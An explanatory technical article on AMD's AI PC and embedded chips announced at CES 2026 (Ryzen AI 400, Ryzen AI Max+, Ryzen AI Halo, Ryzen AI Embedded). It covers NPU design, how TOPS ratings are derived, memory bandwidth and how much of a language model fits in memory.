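# AMD's AI PC and embedded chips announced at CES 2026: Ryzen AI 400, Ryzen AI Max+, Ryzen AI Halo and Ryzen AI Embedded

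## What AMD announced at CES 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 5 January 2026 the American chip maker AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) announced four groups of products that run artificial intelligence models on a personal computer or inside a car or machine, instead of in a data centre. They are the Ryzen AI 400 chips for laptops, two additions to the more powerful Ryzen AI Max+ line, the Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop computer for software developers, and the Ryzen AI Embedded chips for vehicles, factories and robots. AMD made the announcement at CES, the yearly consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, where its chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the opening keynote.

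Su's theme was to "bring AI everywhere, for everyone", according to AMD's press release that day (AMD, 2026). Su also showed AMD's data-centre line: Helios, a rack of MI455X processors for training very large models; the MI440X, for companies that run AI on their own premises; and a preview of the MI500 series planned for 2027.

Most of the AI services people use run in data centres, so a cheap laptop with a network connection can reach them. The usual arguments for running a model locally are shorter delays, lower cost and privacy. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), which announced a class of Windows computers built around local AI, includes all three. A local model works offline and the user's files can stay on the machine, but the model has to fit in the machine's memory and run on its battery or power supply. Most of the terms used to describe these chips relate to those two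 limits.

### The four groups and their buyers

Ryzen AI 400 is the line for ordinary laptops. AMD named Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP, GIGABYTE and Lenovo as makers of these laptops. A parallel PRO version adds security and remote-management tools for corporate IT departments. *AMD Client Updates at CES 2026*, an analysis by the independent industry newsletter More Than Moore, calls Ryzen AI 400 "the real volume story" of the show, meaning the part most likely to end up in large numbers of computers. The newsletter also notes that many PRO functions work only if the laptop maker enables them.

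The two new Ryzen AI Max+ chips, the 392 and the 388, go into expensive thin laptops, workstations and mini-PCs. A much larger graphics processor sets them apart. AMD aims them at people who edit video, play demanding games or run language models at home.

Ryzen AI Halo is a small computer with a chip from the Max+ line. It comes with Windows or Linux and a set of AI tools and models already installed. AMD calls it the company's first own-brand AI developer platform. More Than Moore sees it as a response to Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small Linux desktop for AI developers with 128 GB of memory.

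AMD sells Ryzen AI Embedded chips to manufacturers, which design them into products that may stay in production for years. AMD (2026) offers life cycles of up to ten years for the chips. The P100 series is for car dashboards and industrial equipment, while the X100 series, which has more processor cores, is for robots and other autonomous machines.

All four groups use AMD's Zen 5 CPU, RDNA 3.5 GPU and XDNA 2 NPU designs. They differ in how much of each AMD puts on the silicon (the physical chip). Two product names can also share the same silicon. According to More Than Moore, Ryzen AI 400 uses the previous year's Ryzen AI 300 silicon, but AMD selects the better chips and runs them slightly faster.

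| Product group | Main buyers | Silicon | Availability AMD gave in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 400 and PRO 400 | Laptop users and companies | Same as Ryzen AI 300; up to 12 CPU cores | First systems in January, more in the first quarter; desktops in the second quarter |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 392 and 388 | Creators, gamers, developers | Strix Halo (AMD's code name), with a large GPU | From the first quarter |
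| Ryzen AI Halo | AI developers | A Ryzen AI Max+ chip (Strix Halo) with up to 128 GB of memory | Second quarter; price to follow |
| Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 | Makers of cars, factory equipment and robots | 4 to 12 CPU cores in the P100, up to 16 in the X100 | P100 with 4–6 cores: production in the second quarter. P100 with 8–12 cores: samples in the first quarter. X100: samples in the first half |

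Cars and robots that use AMD's embedded chips may be years from sale. By January, AMD had given some customers samples of the smaller P100 chips. Samples are early chips that manufacturers test and design products around. AMD gave no production date for the other two embedded lines.

### CPU, GPU and NPU

Each of these chips contains three processors. The CPU (central processing unit) has a small number of powerful cores that can follow almost any sequence of instructions, so it runs the operating system and most of an ordinary program. The GPU (graphics processing unit) has many simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, where millions of pixels need similar treatment. The arithmetic in a neural network is similarly repetitive, consisting largely of multiplying and adding big grids of numbers, so GPUs run most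 large AI models.

The NPU (neural processing unit) does only neural-network arithmetic. It is less flexible than the CPU or GPU, which lets it use less energy on each calculation. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* describes the NPU running small AI tasks in the background, leaving the CPU free for other programs and the GPU for graphics. During a video call, for instance, the NPU can blur the background for an hour without draining the battery much. In the same article, the Microsoft engineer Steven Bathiche says a PC with a bigger GPU can shift more of the graphics-heavy work to it. The NPU is therefore mainly useful for saving power, and a big model may well run fastest on the GPU.

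An NPU is also unused unless a programmer has written software for it. Microsoft recommends that developers use Windows ML, a layer of Windows that detects a machine's processors, picks a suitable one and falls back to the GPU or CPU if that one fails. A laptop with a highly rated NPU can therefore still run a particular AI program entirely on its other processors.

Putting the CPU, GPU and NPU on one chip saves space and power, and it lets them work on the same data without passing it between separate components. In AMD's example of an embedded chip in a car, the CPU handles control tasks that must finish on time, the GPU draws up to four high-resolution displays, and the NPU interprets speech and gestures. Separate chips could do the same work, but they would need more wiring and produce more heat.

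### Speed and memory

Chip makers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. They multiply the number of arithmetic circuits by the operations each does per cycle and by the clock speed. An NPU with 10,000 circuits, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second, is rated at 40 TOPS.

That figure is a maximum, and real programs run below it. AMD says in the small print of its CES releases that the number applies "in an optimal scenario and may not be typical". Microsoft is less careful. Its *Minimum system requirements* says a buyer's computer will process at least 40 trillion operations per second without slowing other tasks. AMD's wording is more trustworthy because arithmetic circuits sit idle whenever data reaches them late.

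In a conventional desktop, the CPU has its own memory and the graphics card has a separate, smaller and faster one. Unified memory is a single pool that the CPU, GPU and NPU share. A 60 GB model will not fit on a graphics card with 24 GB, but it will fit in a 128 GB unified pool. According to the newsletter More Than Moore, sharing memory also lets the CPU and GPU use the same data without software having to keep two copies in step, but the pool is still ordinary computer memory, with ordinary limits on how fast a processor can read it.

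Memory bandwidth measures that speed in gigabytes per second (GB/s). At 100 GB/s, a processor needs half a second to read 50 GB. Memory capacity determines which models will load, while bandwidth strongly affects whether they are pleasant to use.

### How a language model uses the hardware

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". The model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The computer combines them with the tokens to predict the next token.

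The work falls into two stages. In prompt processing, also called prefill, the model processes the input. A user who asks for a summary of a long contract waits for this stage to finish before the first word appears. In token generation, also called decode, the model produces the summary one token at a time. During prompt processing, the computer can handle many tokens each time it fetches the parameters from memory, so the speed of its arithmetic is usually what limits it. During token generation, it has to fetch the parameters again for every new token, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. A machine can be fast at one stage and slow at the other, so a single "AI speed" figure is of little use unless the tester names the stage.

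Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits. The rounding can reduce accuracy, but users of small machines often have no alternative. According to Microsoft's guidance for developers, many NPUs accept only low-precision whole numbers, such as 8-bit integers, so a developer must convert a model from its original 32-bit form before it will run on them.

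The last distinction is between dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them each time. A model with 100 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits, occupies about 50 GB. If it is dense, the computer must read all 50 GB to generate each token, so with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s it can generate at most 2 tokens per second. If it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5 billion parameters per token, it still occupies 50 GB of memory, but the computer reads only 2.5 GB per token and the limit is 40 tokens per second. Computers with a lot of memory and middling bandwidth therefore suit mixture-of-experts models far better than dense ones of the same size.

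### Microsoft's 40 TOPS requirement

Microsoft is a major reason AMD's range includes NPUs. On 20 May 2024 Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PC, a label for Windows computers with 16 GB of memory, 256 GB of storage and an approved chip whose NPU reaches at least 40 TOPS. These computers got Windows features that other PCs lacked, including Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what has appeared on the screen, and live translation of speech into English captions. Microsoft uses the term "AI PC" for machines with an NPU below 40 TOPS.

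Almost every AI PC then on sale fell short of the Copilot+ requirement. StorageReview complained that its own recent machines, with Intel and AMD chips, did not qualify. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, lists AMD's Ryzen 8040 at 16 TOPS and Intel's Core Ultra "Meteor Lake" at 12. The first Copilot+ PCs all used Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, rated at 45 TOPS. On 2 June AMD (2024) announced the Ryzen AI 300 series, with a 50 TOPS NPU, and mentioned Copilot+ PCs in the announcement's headline.

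Thirteen days is far too short to design a chip, so AMD was clearly not reacting to the May launch. Microsoft says it developed the NPU for these computers with its silicon partners, which suggests the chip makers knew roughly what would be required well in advance.

The effect is still visible in the 2026 range. From the top of the Ryzen AI 400 series to the bottom, the CPU shrinks from 12 cores to 4 and the GPU from 16 compute units (its basic building blocks) to 4, but the NPU rating falls only from 60 TOPS to 50. AMD lowers the price mostly by cutting other parts of the chip, because a laptop chip under 40 TOPS would lose the label. Its embedded chips, for which there is no such label, start at 30 TOPS. More Than Moore also describes the 2026 line-up as a way to get qualifying chips into cheaper laptops.

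Buyers had much less to do with it. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites an estimate from the research firm IDC that Copilot+ PCs made up 2.3 percent of Windows machines sold in the first quarter of 2025. Omdia, another research firm, expected the broader class of AI PCs to reach 55 percent of all computers shipped in 2026, but its analyst Kieren Jessop attributed that to manufacturers' product plans. People buy a new computer that happens to have an NPU, so high sales of AI PCs are weak evidence that buyers wanted the AI.

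In 2026 Microsoft made Windows AI features less dependent on the NPU. It opened a preview that lets developers run some of Windows' built-in AI functions on the CPU or GPU of computers outside the Copilot+ class. TechSpot reported an experimental version that runs Microsoft's small language model on Nvidia graphics cards. In September the Copilot+ label also began to disappear. Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, reported from an interview with the Microsoft executive in charge of Surface that the company no longer calls its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs. The 40 TOPS requirement still applies to the features that depend on it (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft is quietly killing the Copilot+ PC brand*).

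By then Microsoft and Nvidia were also backing a different kind of AI computer. IDC's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Are Betting the Future of the PC Is Agents* (2026) contrasts the older Windows emphasis on NPUs and small, constant tasks with Nvidia's RTX Spark, a platform with a strong GPU and a large pool of unified memory. AMD's January announcement had covered both approaches, with Ryzen AI 400 fitting the first and Ryzen AI Max+ and Halo fitting the second. A TOPS rating that is useful for judging one of AMD's products can therefore be nearly irrelevant to another.

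There are several kinds of evidence on how well these products perform. Specifications give the size and rated speed of the parts, which can be used to calculate upper limits, such as the most tokens per second a given memory could allow. AMD's own tests report real measurements, though AMD chose the rivals and the settings. Outside testers choose their own, usually on one or two machines. Reports on the software show whether programs use the hardware at all, and dates, prices and sales show what people could buy and what they paid.

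## Ryzen AI 400 on paper: the laptop chips and what changed from the 300 series

AMD advertises the Ryzen AI 400 series as having an NPU of up to 60 TOPS. Only one of the seven consumer laptop chips, the Ryzen AI 9 HX 475, has that rating. The HX 470 has 55 TOPS and the other five have 50, which still clears Microsoft's minimum of 40. These are the specifications AMD gave in January 2026:

| Model | CPU cores | Boost clock | Cache | GPU compute units | NPU rating |
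|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 475 | 12 | 5.2 GHz | 36 MB | 16 | 60 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 | 12 | 5.2 GHz | 36 MB | 16 | 55 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 9 465 | 10 | 5.0 GHz | 34 MB | 12 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 7 450 | 8 | 5.1 GHz | 24 MB | 8 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 7 445 | 6 | 4.6 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 5 435 | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 5 430 | 4 | 4.5 GHz | 12 MB | 4 | 50 TOPS |

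The boost clock is the highest speed a CPU core can reach, usually in short bursts. All seven chips have a base clock of 2.0 GHz. Cache is fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data, so the cores read from main memory less often. Laptop makers can set the power limit from 15 to 54 watts, so two laptops with the same chip may run at quite different speeds.

The product names are a poor guide to the hardware. "Ryzen AI 7" covers both the 450, with eight cores and eight GPU units, and the 445, with six cores and four GPU units. In the table, the 445 differs only by 0.1 GHz of boost clock from the 435, which AMD sells as a "Ryzen AI 5".

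The top two chips, the HX 475 and HX 470, differ only in the NPU; AMD's sheet for salespeople lists the same CPU, memory and graphics figures for both (AMD, 2025). On these specifications, someone who never uses the NPU has no reason to prefer the HX 475.

### Zen 5 and Zen 5c cores

The core counts include both Zen 5 cores and Zen 5c cores, a compact version that can run all the same programs. According to More Than Moore, Zen 5c has half as much L3 cache (the largest level of cache) per core, and AMD limits its clock speed. The lower maximum speed allows circuits to be placed closer together, so each compact core takes up less silicon.

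The four-core 430 has one Zen 5 core and three Zen 5c cores. The six-core chips have two Zen 5 and four Zen 5c, the eight-core 450 has four of each, and the twelve-core chips have four Zen 5 and eight Zen 5c. The ten-core 465 appears to be a twelve-core chip with two cores switched off, probably Zen 5c cores.

The HX 475 has four more cores than the 450, and all four are compact. They help with jobs that can be split into many parts, such as exporting a video. A program that uses only one core gains very little, because both chips have full-size cores that can run it, boosting to 5.1 GHz on the 450 and 5.2 GHz on the HX 475.

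### What changed from the HX 375 to the HX 475

The HX 375 was the top chip of the Ryzen AI 300 series, which makes it the fairest comparison for the HX 475. More Than Moore gives these figures for the two:

| Specification | HX 375 | HX 475 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 4 Zen 5 + 8 Zen 5c | 4 Zen 5 + 8 Zen 5c | None |
| Base clock | 2.0 GHz | 2.0 GHz | None |
| Boost clock | 5.1 GHz | 5.2 GHz | +2% |
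| Power range | 15–54 W, 28 W by default | 15–54 W, 28 W by default | None |
| Memory speed | 8000 MT/s | 8533 MT/s | +7% |
| GPU | 16 units at up to 2.9 GHz | 16 units at up to 3.1 GHz | +7% |
| NPU rating | 55 TOPS | 60 TOPS | +9% |

MT/s stands for millions of transfers per second between the chip and its memory. These chips move 16 bytes per transfer, so their theoretical memory bandwidth rises from 128 to about 137 GB/s. For a dense model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 GB, that raises the maximum generation speed from 32 to 34 tokens per second, a difference few people would notice.

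According to *AMD Reveals New Ryzen AI 400 Series, Ryzen AI Max+*, from the hardware news site ServeTheHome, the new models reuse the two chips in the 300 series. The HX 475, HX 470 and 465 use the larger chip, Strix Point, and the 445, 435 and 430 use the smaller Krackan Point. The 450 has Krackan Point's mix of cores and GPU units, but unlike the other small models it supports the faster 8533 MT/s memory. ServeTheHome suspects that AMD may be using the 450 to sell Strix Point chips with faulty parts switched off.

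That would be normal practice. Chips of the same design vary a little, so the manufacturer tests each one, sells the best as faster models, and disables defective cores in others, a process called binning.

The cheapest chip, the 430, changed more than the most expensive one. ServeTheHome reports that it has four GPU units where its predecessor had two, which should nearly double its graphics performance. That account fits the four-core Ryzen AI 5 330, the closer match to the 430. More Than Moore describes the 430 as effectively unchanged, but it compares the chip with the six-core Ryzen AI 5 340.

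The Ryzen AI 400 series reuses old silicon under a new number. ServeTheHome points out that PC makers like to have a new product to sell every year, while AMD brings out a new design about every two years. AMD says that AI PCs are moving "from early adoption to mainstream utility", and that the series brings more computing power and "broader platform reach". More Than Moore largely accepts the commercial logic, arguing that PC makers had become less interested in showpiece chips and that AMD needed a range as finely divided as Intel's.

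This is a reasonable argument to make to a laptop maker, but it gives owners of 300-series laptops little reason to upgrade. Even the mid-range NPU rating is not new, since the older Ryzen AI 7 350 already had 50 TOPS. AMD's sales sheet overstates the improvement. Its chart, which is supposed to show the top model of each series, lists Ryzen AI 400 at 60 TOPS and Ryzen AI 300 at 50. The 300 series' HX 375 had 55, so the top rating rose 9 percent, not 20.

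### How an XDNA 2 NPU works

The NPU in these chips is a grid of small processors. Each of its eight columns has four compute tiles that do the arithmetic, one memory tile, and one interface tile that connects the column to the computer's main memory. *Striking the Balance* (Taka, Roesti and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to program the NPU written partly by AMD engineers, lists 64 KB of local memory for each of the 32 compute tiles and 512 KB for each memory tile. The memory tiles hold 4 MB in total. A language model takes up gigabytes, so nearly all of it stays in main memory and passes through the NPU in small blocks.

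Santan (2024), in *AMD NPU*, the documentation for AMD's Linux driver, sets out how a program gets onto the grid. Together with the account by Taka and colleagues of multiplying two large grids of numbers, it gives this sequence:

1. Before anything runs, a compiler translates the job into a small program for each compute tile and a schedule for moving the data.
2. The driver reserves one or more columns. A microcontroller inside the NPU loads the programs and sets up the connections between tiles.
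3. The interface tiles copy blocks of data from main memory into the memory tiles.
4. The memory tiles pass smaller blocks to the compute tiles. One block often goes to a whole row or column at once, because several tiles need the same numbers.
5. Each compute tile multiplies and adds while the next blocks are already on their way. It keeps a running total in its own memory until the result is complete.
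6. The results travel back through the memory tiles to main memory, and the microcontroller notifies the CPU that the job has finished.

The driver can divide the grid by column, so several programs can use the NPU at the same time. Santan gives a limit of 16 for Strix Point.

The NPU differs from a CPU or GPU mainly in how data reaches the arithmetic circuits. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes CPUs and GPUs as pulling data, meaning that a program requests a number and the hardware finds it in a cache or fetches it from memory. On the NPU, the software pushes each block of data to the right tile at a planned time. This saves the circuitry and energy a CPU uses to manage caches, and it suits neural networks because their calculations follow a pattern known in advance. However, a badly planned program leaves the tiles idle.

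Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at AMD, measured how much the planning matters. They tested attention, the operation in which a language model works out how strongly each token relates to the others, on a Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 from the 300 series. The longest input was 32,768 tokens. Running each stage separately, with the intermediate results going out to main memory and back, took 7.3 seconds. Passing those results through the memory tiles took 1.8 seconds. Keeping them inside the compute tiles took 0.9 seconds, which was eight times faster than the first plan on the same hardware with the same TOPS rating.

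The fastest version also did 6.5 times as much work per joule as the GPU on the same chip. The GPU code was optimised too, so this is decent evidence for the common claim that NPUs save power, but it covers only one of the many operations in a complete program.

AMD's TOPS ratings are for int8, which stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 in 8 bits. The NPU also handles bf16, a 16-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. Each bf16 number has its own exponent, which sets its scale like the 6 in "10⁶" in scientific notation. XDNA 2 adds block floating point, in which eight numbers share one exponent. This saves space but loses some accuracy when the eight numbers differ greatly in size. According to Wang and colleagues, each tile can do 512 multiplications per clock cycle in this format, the same as the int8 figure used below.

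In practice, the formats give very different speeds. Taka and colleagues reached 38.05 TOPS on large multiplications in int8 but 14.71 in bf16. *TileFuse* (2026), a paper on running quantised language models on AMD's NPUs, cites 28.5 TOPS with block floating point. A developer who cannot convert a model to one of the compact formats without spoiling its answers gets much less speed from a "50 TOPS" NPU.

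### Where the 60 TOPS comes from

For this grid of tiles, the TOPS calculation is:

TOPS = compute tiles × multiply-accumulates per tile per cycle × 2 × clock speed in Hz ÷ 1 trillion

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition to a running total, which is why the formula counts it twice. *Getting peak TOPS on a Ryzen AI 7 350 NPU*, a blog post by a programmer with a Framework laptop, works through the figures for a 300-series chip. In each cycle a tile can multiply two 8-by-8 grids of int8 numbers. The result has 64 entries and each entry needs 8 multiplications, so the tile does 512 multiply-accumulates. The programmer measured the clock speed at about 1.8 GHz, and Taka and colleagues read the same maximum from the driver on the same model of chip. The result is:

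32 × 512 × 2 × 1.8 billion ÷ 1 trillion = 59 TOPS

AMD advertises that chip at 50 TOPS, but a test the programmer wrote reached 56.28. A diagnostic tool that comes with AMD's driver reported 51 on the same laptop, which supports the blog post's guess that AMD allowed for some overhead and then chose a round number.

A faster clock is the obvious explanation for the rise to 60 TOPS, because every XDNA 2 NPU has the same 32 tiles and ServeTheHome reports that AMD raised the NPU clocks in the 400 series. The blog post also suggests this but has no proof. The formula gives a required clock of 1.53 GHz for 50 TOPS, 1.68 GHz for 55 and 1.83 GHz for 60.

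The NPU in the Ryzen AI 7 350, rated at 50 TOPS, already runs at 1.8 GHz. If AMD rates the HX 475 at its full theoretical peak, that chip's NPU needs to run at only 1.83 GHz, less than 2 percent faster. If AMD rates both chips the same margin below their peaks, the HX 475's NPU must run at about 2.16 GHz, which is 20 percent faster. A higher clock speed can explain the new rating in either case, but the size of the real improvement depends on the HX 475's actual NPU clock speed, which the blog post's author could not find in any AMD document. Someone with an HX 475 laptop could determine it by running the same test.

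The clock doesn't always run at its maximum speed, either. Wang and colleagues fixed it at 1.3 GHz for their experiments, where the formula gives 43 TOPS.

Waiting for data can reduce throughput far more than a slower clock does. The test that reached 56.28 TOPS kept all its data inside the compute tiles, while Taka and colleagues included transfers from main memory. When they used the block sizes that ran fastest on a single tile, the whole grid managed only 17.86 TOPS in one test because the tiles were waiting for data. They then chose blocks that let the tiles reuse each piece of data more often, and their best int8 result was the 38.05 TOPS given above, about two thirds of the theoretical peak. Their computer had DDR5-5600 memory, which is slower than the memory in most Ryzen AI 400 laptops. A job limited by memory in this way would gain nothing from a higher TOPS rating.

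### How the ratings compare with Intel's and Qualcomm's

Intel announced its Core Ultra Series 3 laptop chips, code-named Panther Lake, on the same day as AMD's. Intel (2026) lists 14 models with NPU ratings from 46 to 50 TOPS. AMD's HX 475, at 60 TOPS, is rated 20 percent higher than Intel's best. Most of AMD's range is rated at 50 TOPS, which matches Intel's upper models and is up to 4 TOPS more than its cheapest. A 4 TOPS difference means little, because an AMD chip rated at 50 can reach 56 in a test.

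AMD's sales sheet also lists "25% more NPU TOPS" in a comparison of the HX 470 with Intel's older Core Ultra 9 288V. According to an asterisked note, that figure is for the HX 475, which has 60 TOPS to the Intel chip's 48. The HX 470 has 55, 15 percent more than the Intel chip.

The same sheet describes AMD's NPU as the most powerful "for x86-based systems". x86 is the family of processors that AMD and Intel make, so the claim excludes Qualcomm's laptop chips, which are Arm. Qualcomm rates the NPU of its Snapdragon X2 Elite, announced in September 2025, at 80 TOPS, a third more than the HX 475.

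Ratings also leave out which number formats an NPU supports, and a program written for one company's formats may need converting before it runs well on another's. Measurements by Taka and colleagues show AMD NPUs running bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), a survey of AI chips, incorrectly describes AMD's NPUs as limited to 8-bit integers. It describes Qualcomm's the same way and credits Intel's previous generation with 16-bit floating-point support.

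A large model may well run fastest on the GPU, which has its own TOPS rating. Intel rates its largest Series 3 GPU at 122 TOPS, more than twice the rating of the NPU in the same processor.

### The PRO 400 models for companies

AMD announced six PRO laptop chips in January: the HX PRO 475, HX PRO 470, PRO 465, PRO 450, PRO 440 and PRO 435. ServeTheHome describes them as the same silicon as the consumer chips with business features turned on, so a PRO chip has the same cores and clock speeds as the consumer chip with the same number. The PRO 440 has no consumer laptop equivalent. It has six cores, like the 445, but a higher boost clock (4.8 GHz instead of 4.6) and more cache (22 MB instead of 14). The four-core 430 has no PRO version.

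The extra features include security and remote-management tools, which don't make the chip faster at AI. Memory Guard encrypts the contents of the computer's memory, which makes it harder for a thief to read data from a stolen laptop that is asleep. If the laptop maker enables it, the chips can also support Pluton, a security processor designed by Microsoft that keeps passwords and encryption keys inside the main chip. The remote-management tools let an IT department diagnose and restore a faulty computer without sending anyone to the user's desk.

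### The desktop versions

AMD announced Ryzen AI 400 chips for desktop computers on 2 March 2026, at the Mobile World Congress trade show in Barcelona. The 300 series had been available only in laptops and other machines with soldered-in processors. The desktop chips fit AM5, AMD's existing desktop socket, and AMD calls them the first desktop chips to support Copilot+ features.

The twelve models are based on three designs. Each design comes in a 65-watt version, with a name ending in G, and a 35-watt version for small or quiet computers, with a name ending in GE. Each version also has a PRO counterpart.

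| Desktop model | CPU cores | Boost clock | Cache | GPU compute units | NPU rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 7 450G and 450GE | 8 | 5.1 GHz | 24 MB | 8 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 5 440G and 440GE | 6 | 4.8 GHz | 22 MB | 4 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI 5 435G and 435GE | 6 | 4.5 GHz | 14 MB | 4 | 50 TOPS |

AMD gives the 35-watt chips the same boost clocks as the 65-watt ones. A boost clock is a short-term maximum, so the lower power limit will probably reduce performance mainly in long jobs that use every core.

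The desktop chips have at most eight cores, eight GPU units and 50 TOPS, although a desktop computer has far more room for cooling than a laptop. AMD offers no desktop version of the 465, HX 470 or HX 475. Desktop buyers can make up for the small GPU by adding a graphics card, so the NPU is mostly useful for the Windows features that require one.

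## Ryzen AI Max+ and Ryzen AI Halo: what the shared memory can hold and how fast it can run a model

The Ryzen AI Max+ 395 can run far larger language models than AMD's top Ryzen AI 400 laptop chip, even though its NPU is rated at 50 TOPS rather than 60. It has two and a half times as many GPU compute units, nearly twice the memory bandwidth and up to 128 GB of shared memory. These specifications and a model's size are enough to calculate whether the model will fit in memory and its maximum possible speed.

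### Inside Strix Halo

Strix Halo, the design behind the Max+ chips, has three pieces of silicon in one package, whereas a Ryzen AI 400 chip is a single piece. Two of the three are CPU chiplets with up to eight cores each. The third holds the 40-unit GPU, the NPU and the connections to memory, and it accounts for about 70 percent of the silicon. *AMD Ryzen AI Max+ "Strix Halo" Die Exposed and Annotated* gives its area as 308 mm², against 67 mm² for each CPU chiplet. According to an AMD interview with Notebookcheck, the CPU cores are all full-size Zen 5 cores of the kind in AMD's desktop processors, not compact Zen 5c cores.

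AMD specifies a 256-bit memory connection for the 395, twice as wide as the one in Ryzen AI 400. It moves 32 bytes per transfer, at 8,000 million transfers per second:

32 bytes × 8 billion transfers per second = 256 GB/s

The three processors share that bandwidth, but the CPU cannot use all of it. *AMD's Chiplet APU* (2025), by the processor analysis site Chips and Cheese, puts the most that one CPU chiplet can read at 64 GB/s, because its link carries 32 bytes per cycle at about 2 GHz. The site measured 124 GB/s with both chiplets reading at once. A language model running on the CPU alone would therefore generate text at no more than about half the speed the memory allows.

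Chips and Cheese's *Strix Halo’s Memory Subsystem* (2025) describes a test of whether the CPU and GPU can share data without copying it. The tester set aside 256 MB of memory, changed a single 32-bit number in it and timed how long the change took to pass between the two processors. Some other integrated GPUs copy the whole block, but the delay here was far too short for that.

Sharing memory also means the CPU waits longer for data when the GPU is busy. The wait rises from a baseline of around 140 nanoseconds to about 200 in several games and more than 300 in a stress test. Other programs may feel slower while a large model is running.

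The GPU also has 32 MB of cache, which the same site measured at just under 1 TB/s, almost four times the speed of main memory. This helps in games but does little for a 16 GB language model. The model is 500 times the size of the cache, so the GPU has to read nearly all the parameters from main memory for every token.

### The 395, 392 and 388

AMD launched the 395 in January 2025 and added the 392 and 388 a year later. TechSpot's *AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395* gives the clocks and cache of the older chip, and AMD those of the two new ones:

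| Model | CPU cores | Base / boost clock | Cache | GPU compute units | NPU rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 16 | 3.0 / 5.1 GHz | 80 MB | 40 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 392 | 12 | 3.2 / 5.0 GHz | 76 MB | 40 | 50 TOPS |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 388 | 8 | 3.6 / 5.0 GHz | 40 MB | 40 | 50 TOPS |

The new chips have fewer CPU cores but the full GPU. The older 12-core and 8-core models, the Max 390 and Max PRO 385, had smaller GPUs as well as smaller CPUs. AMD's specifications list 32 GPU units for each.

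AMD probably cut the 388 down to a single CPU chiplet, because its 40 MB of cache is exactly what one complete chiplet has. The 392's 76 MB is consistent with two chiplets with four of their sixteen cores switched off.

For a language model that runs entirely on the GPU, the cheaper chips should be as fast as the 395 if they have the same memory and power. However, AMD lets manufacturers set the 392 and 388 anywhere from 45 to 120 watts, and a thin laptop at the lower end may not sustain the GPU's top clock speed. Manufacturers can also install less than the maximum 128 GB of memory. The Strix Halo tablet that ASUS lent to Chips and Cheese had 32 GB, enough for a model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits but not for one with 120 billion.

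### The Ryzen AI Halo box

AMD lists the Ryzen AI Halo mini-PC with a Max+ 395 processor rated at 120 watts, 128 GB of memory at 256 GB/s and a 2 TB drive. The machine is 15 cm square and 4.5 cm high, and weighs less than 1.2 kg. It has three USB-C ports plus a fourth for power, an HDMI port, Wi-Fi 7 and 10-gigabit Ethernet. It runs Windows 11 or a customised version of Debian Linux, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review*.

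None of this hardware makes a model run faster than it would on another well-cooled Max+ 395 computer with 128 GB of memory. The main reasons to choose it over those machines are the preinstalled software and AMD's direct support.

AMD has published instructions for linking several Halos to run a model too big for one, but the Halo's network port carries only 10 gigabits per second (1.25 GB/s). Nvidia's DGX Spark has a 200-gigabit connection, and Peddie (2026) says in *AMD is ready to ship Halo* that two linked Sparks can run a model with 405 billion parameters.

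### Fitting 200 billion parameters into memory

AMD says the Halo can run models with up to 200 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up:

200 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 100 billion bytes, or 100 GB

The computer has 128 GB of shared memory, but Windows can assign at most 96 GB of it to the GPU, according to Addison's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, a commissioned test of the machine. A 100 GB model may still fit, depending on the units used for the two sizes.

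A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. Memory comes in multiples of the gibibyte (GiB), which is 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.074 billion, but manufacturers and settings menus usually write "GB" for both. The Windows limit is almost certainly 96 GiB. The model's 100 GB is 93.1 GiB, so it fits with 2.9 GiB to spare.

That space has to hold everything else the GPU needs, above all the key-value cache. This is where a language model keeps the results of processing earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new one. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), a paper on the speed of token generation, gives this formula for its size when each number takes 2 bytes:

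Cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. A head is one of the parallel parts of the attention calculation.

For example, GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download, has 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 64 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Half the layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so they add little to the cache. The other 18 need about 37 KB per token, or 4.8 GB (4.5 GiB) at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens. A 200-billion-parameter model with a cache of that size would no longer fit within the Windows limit.

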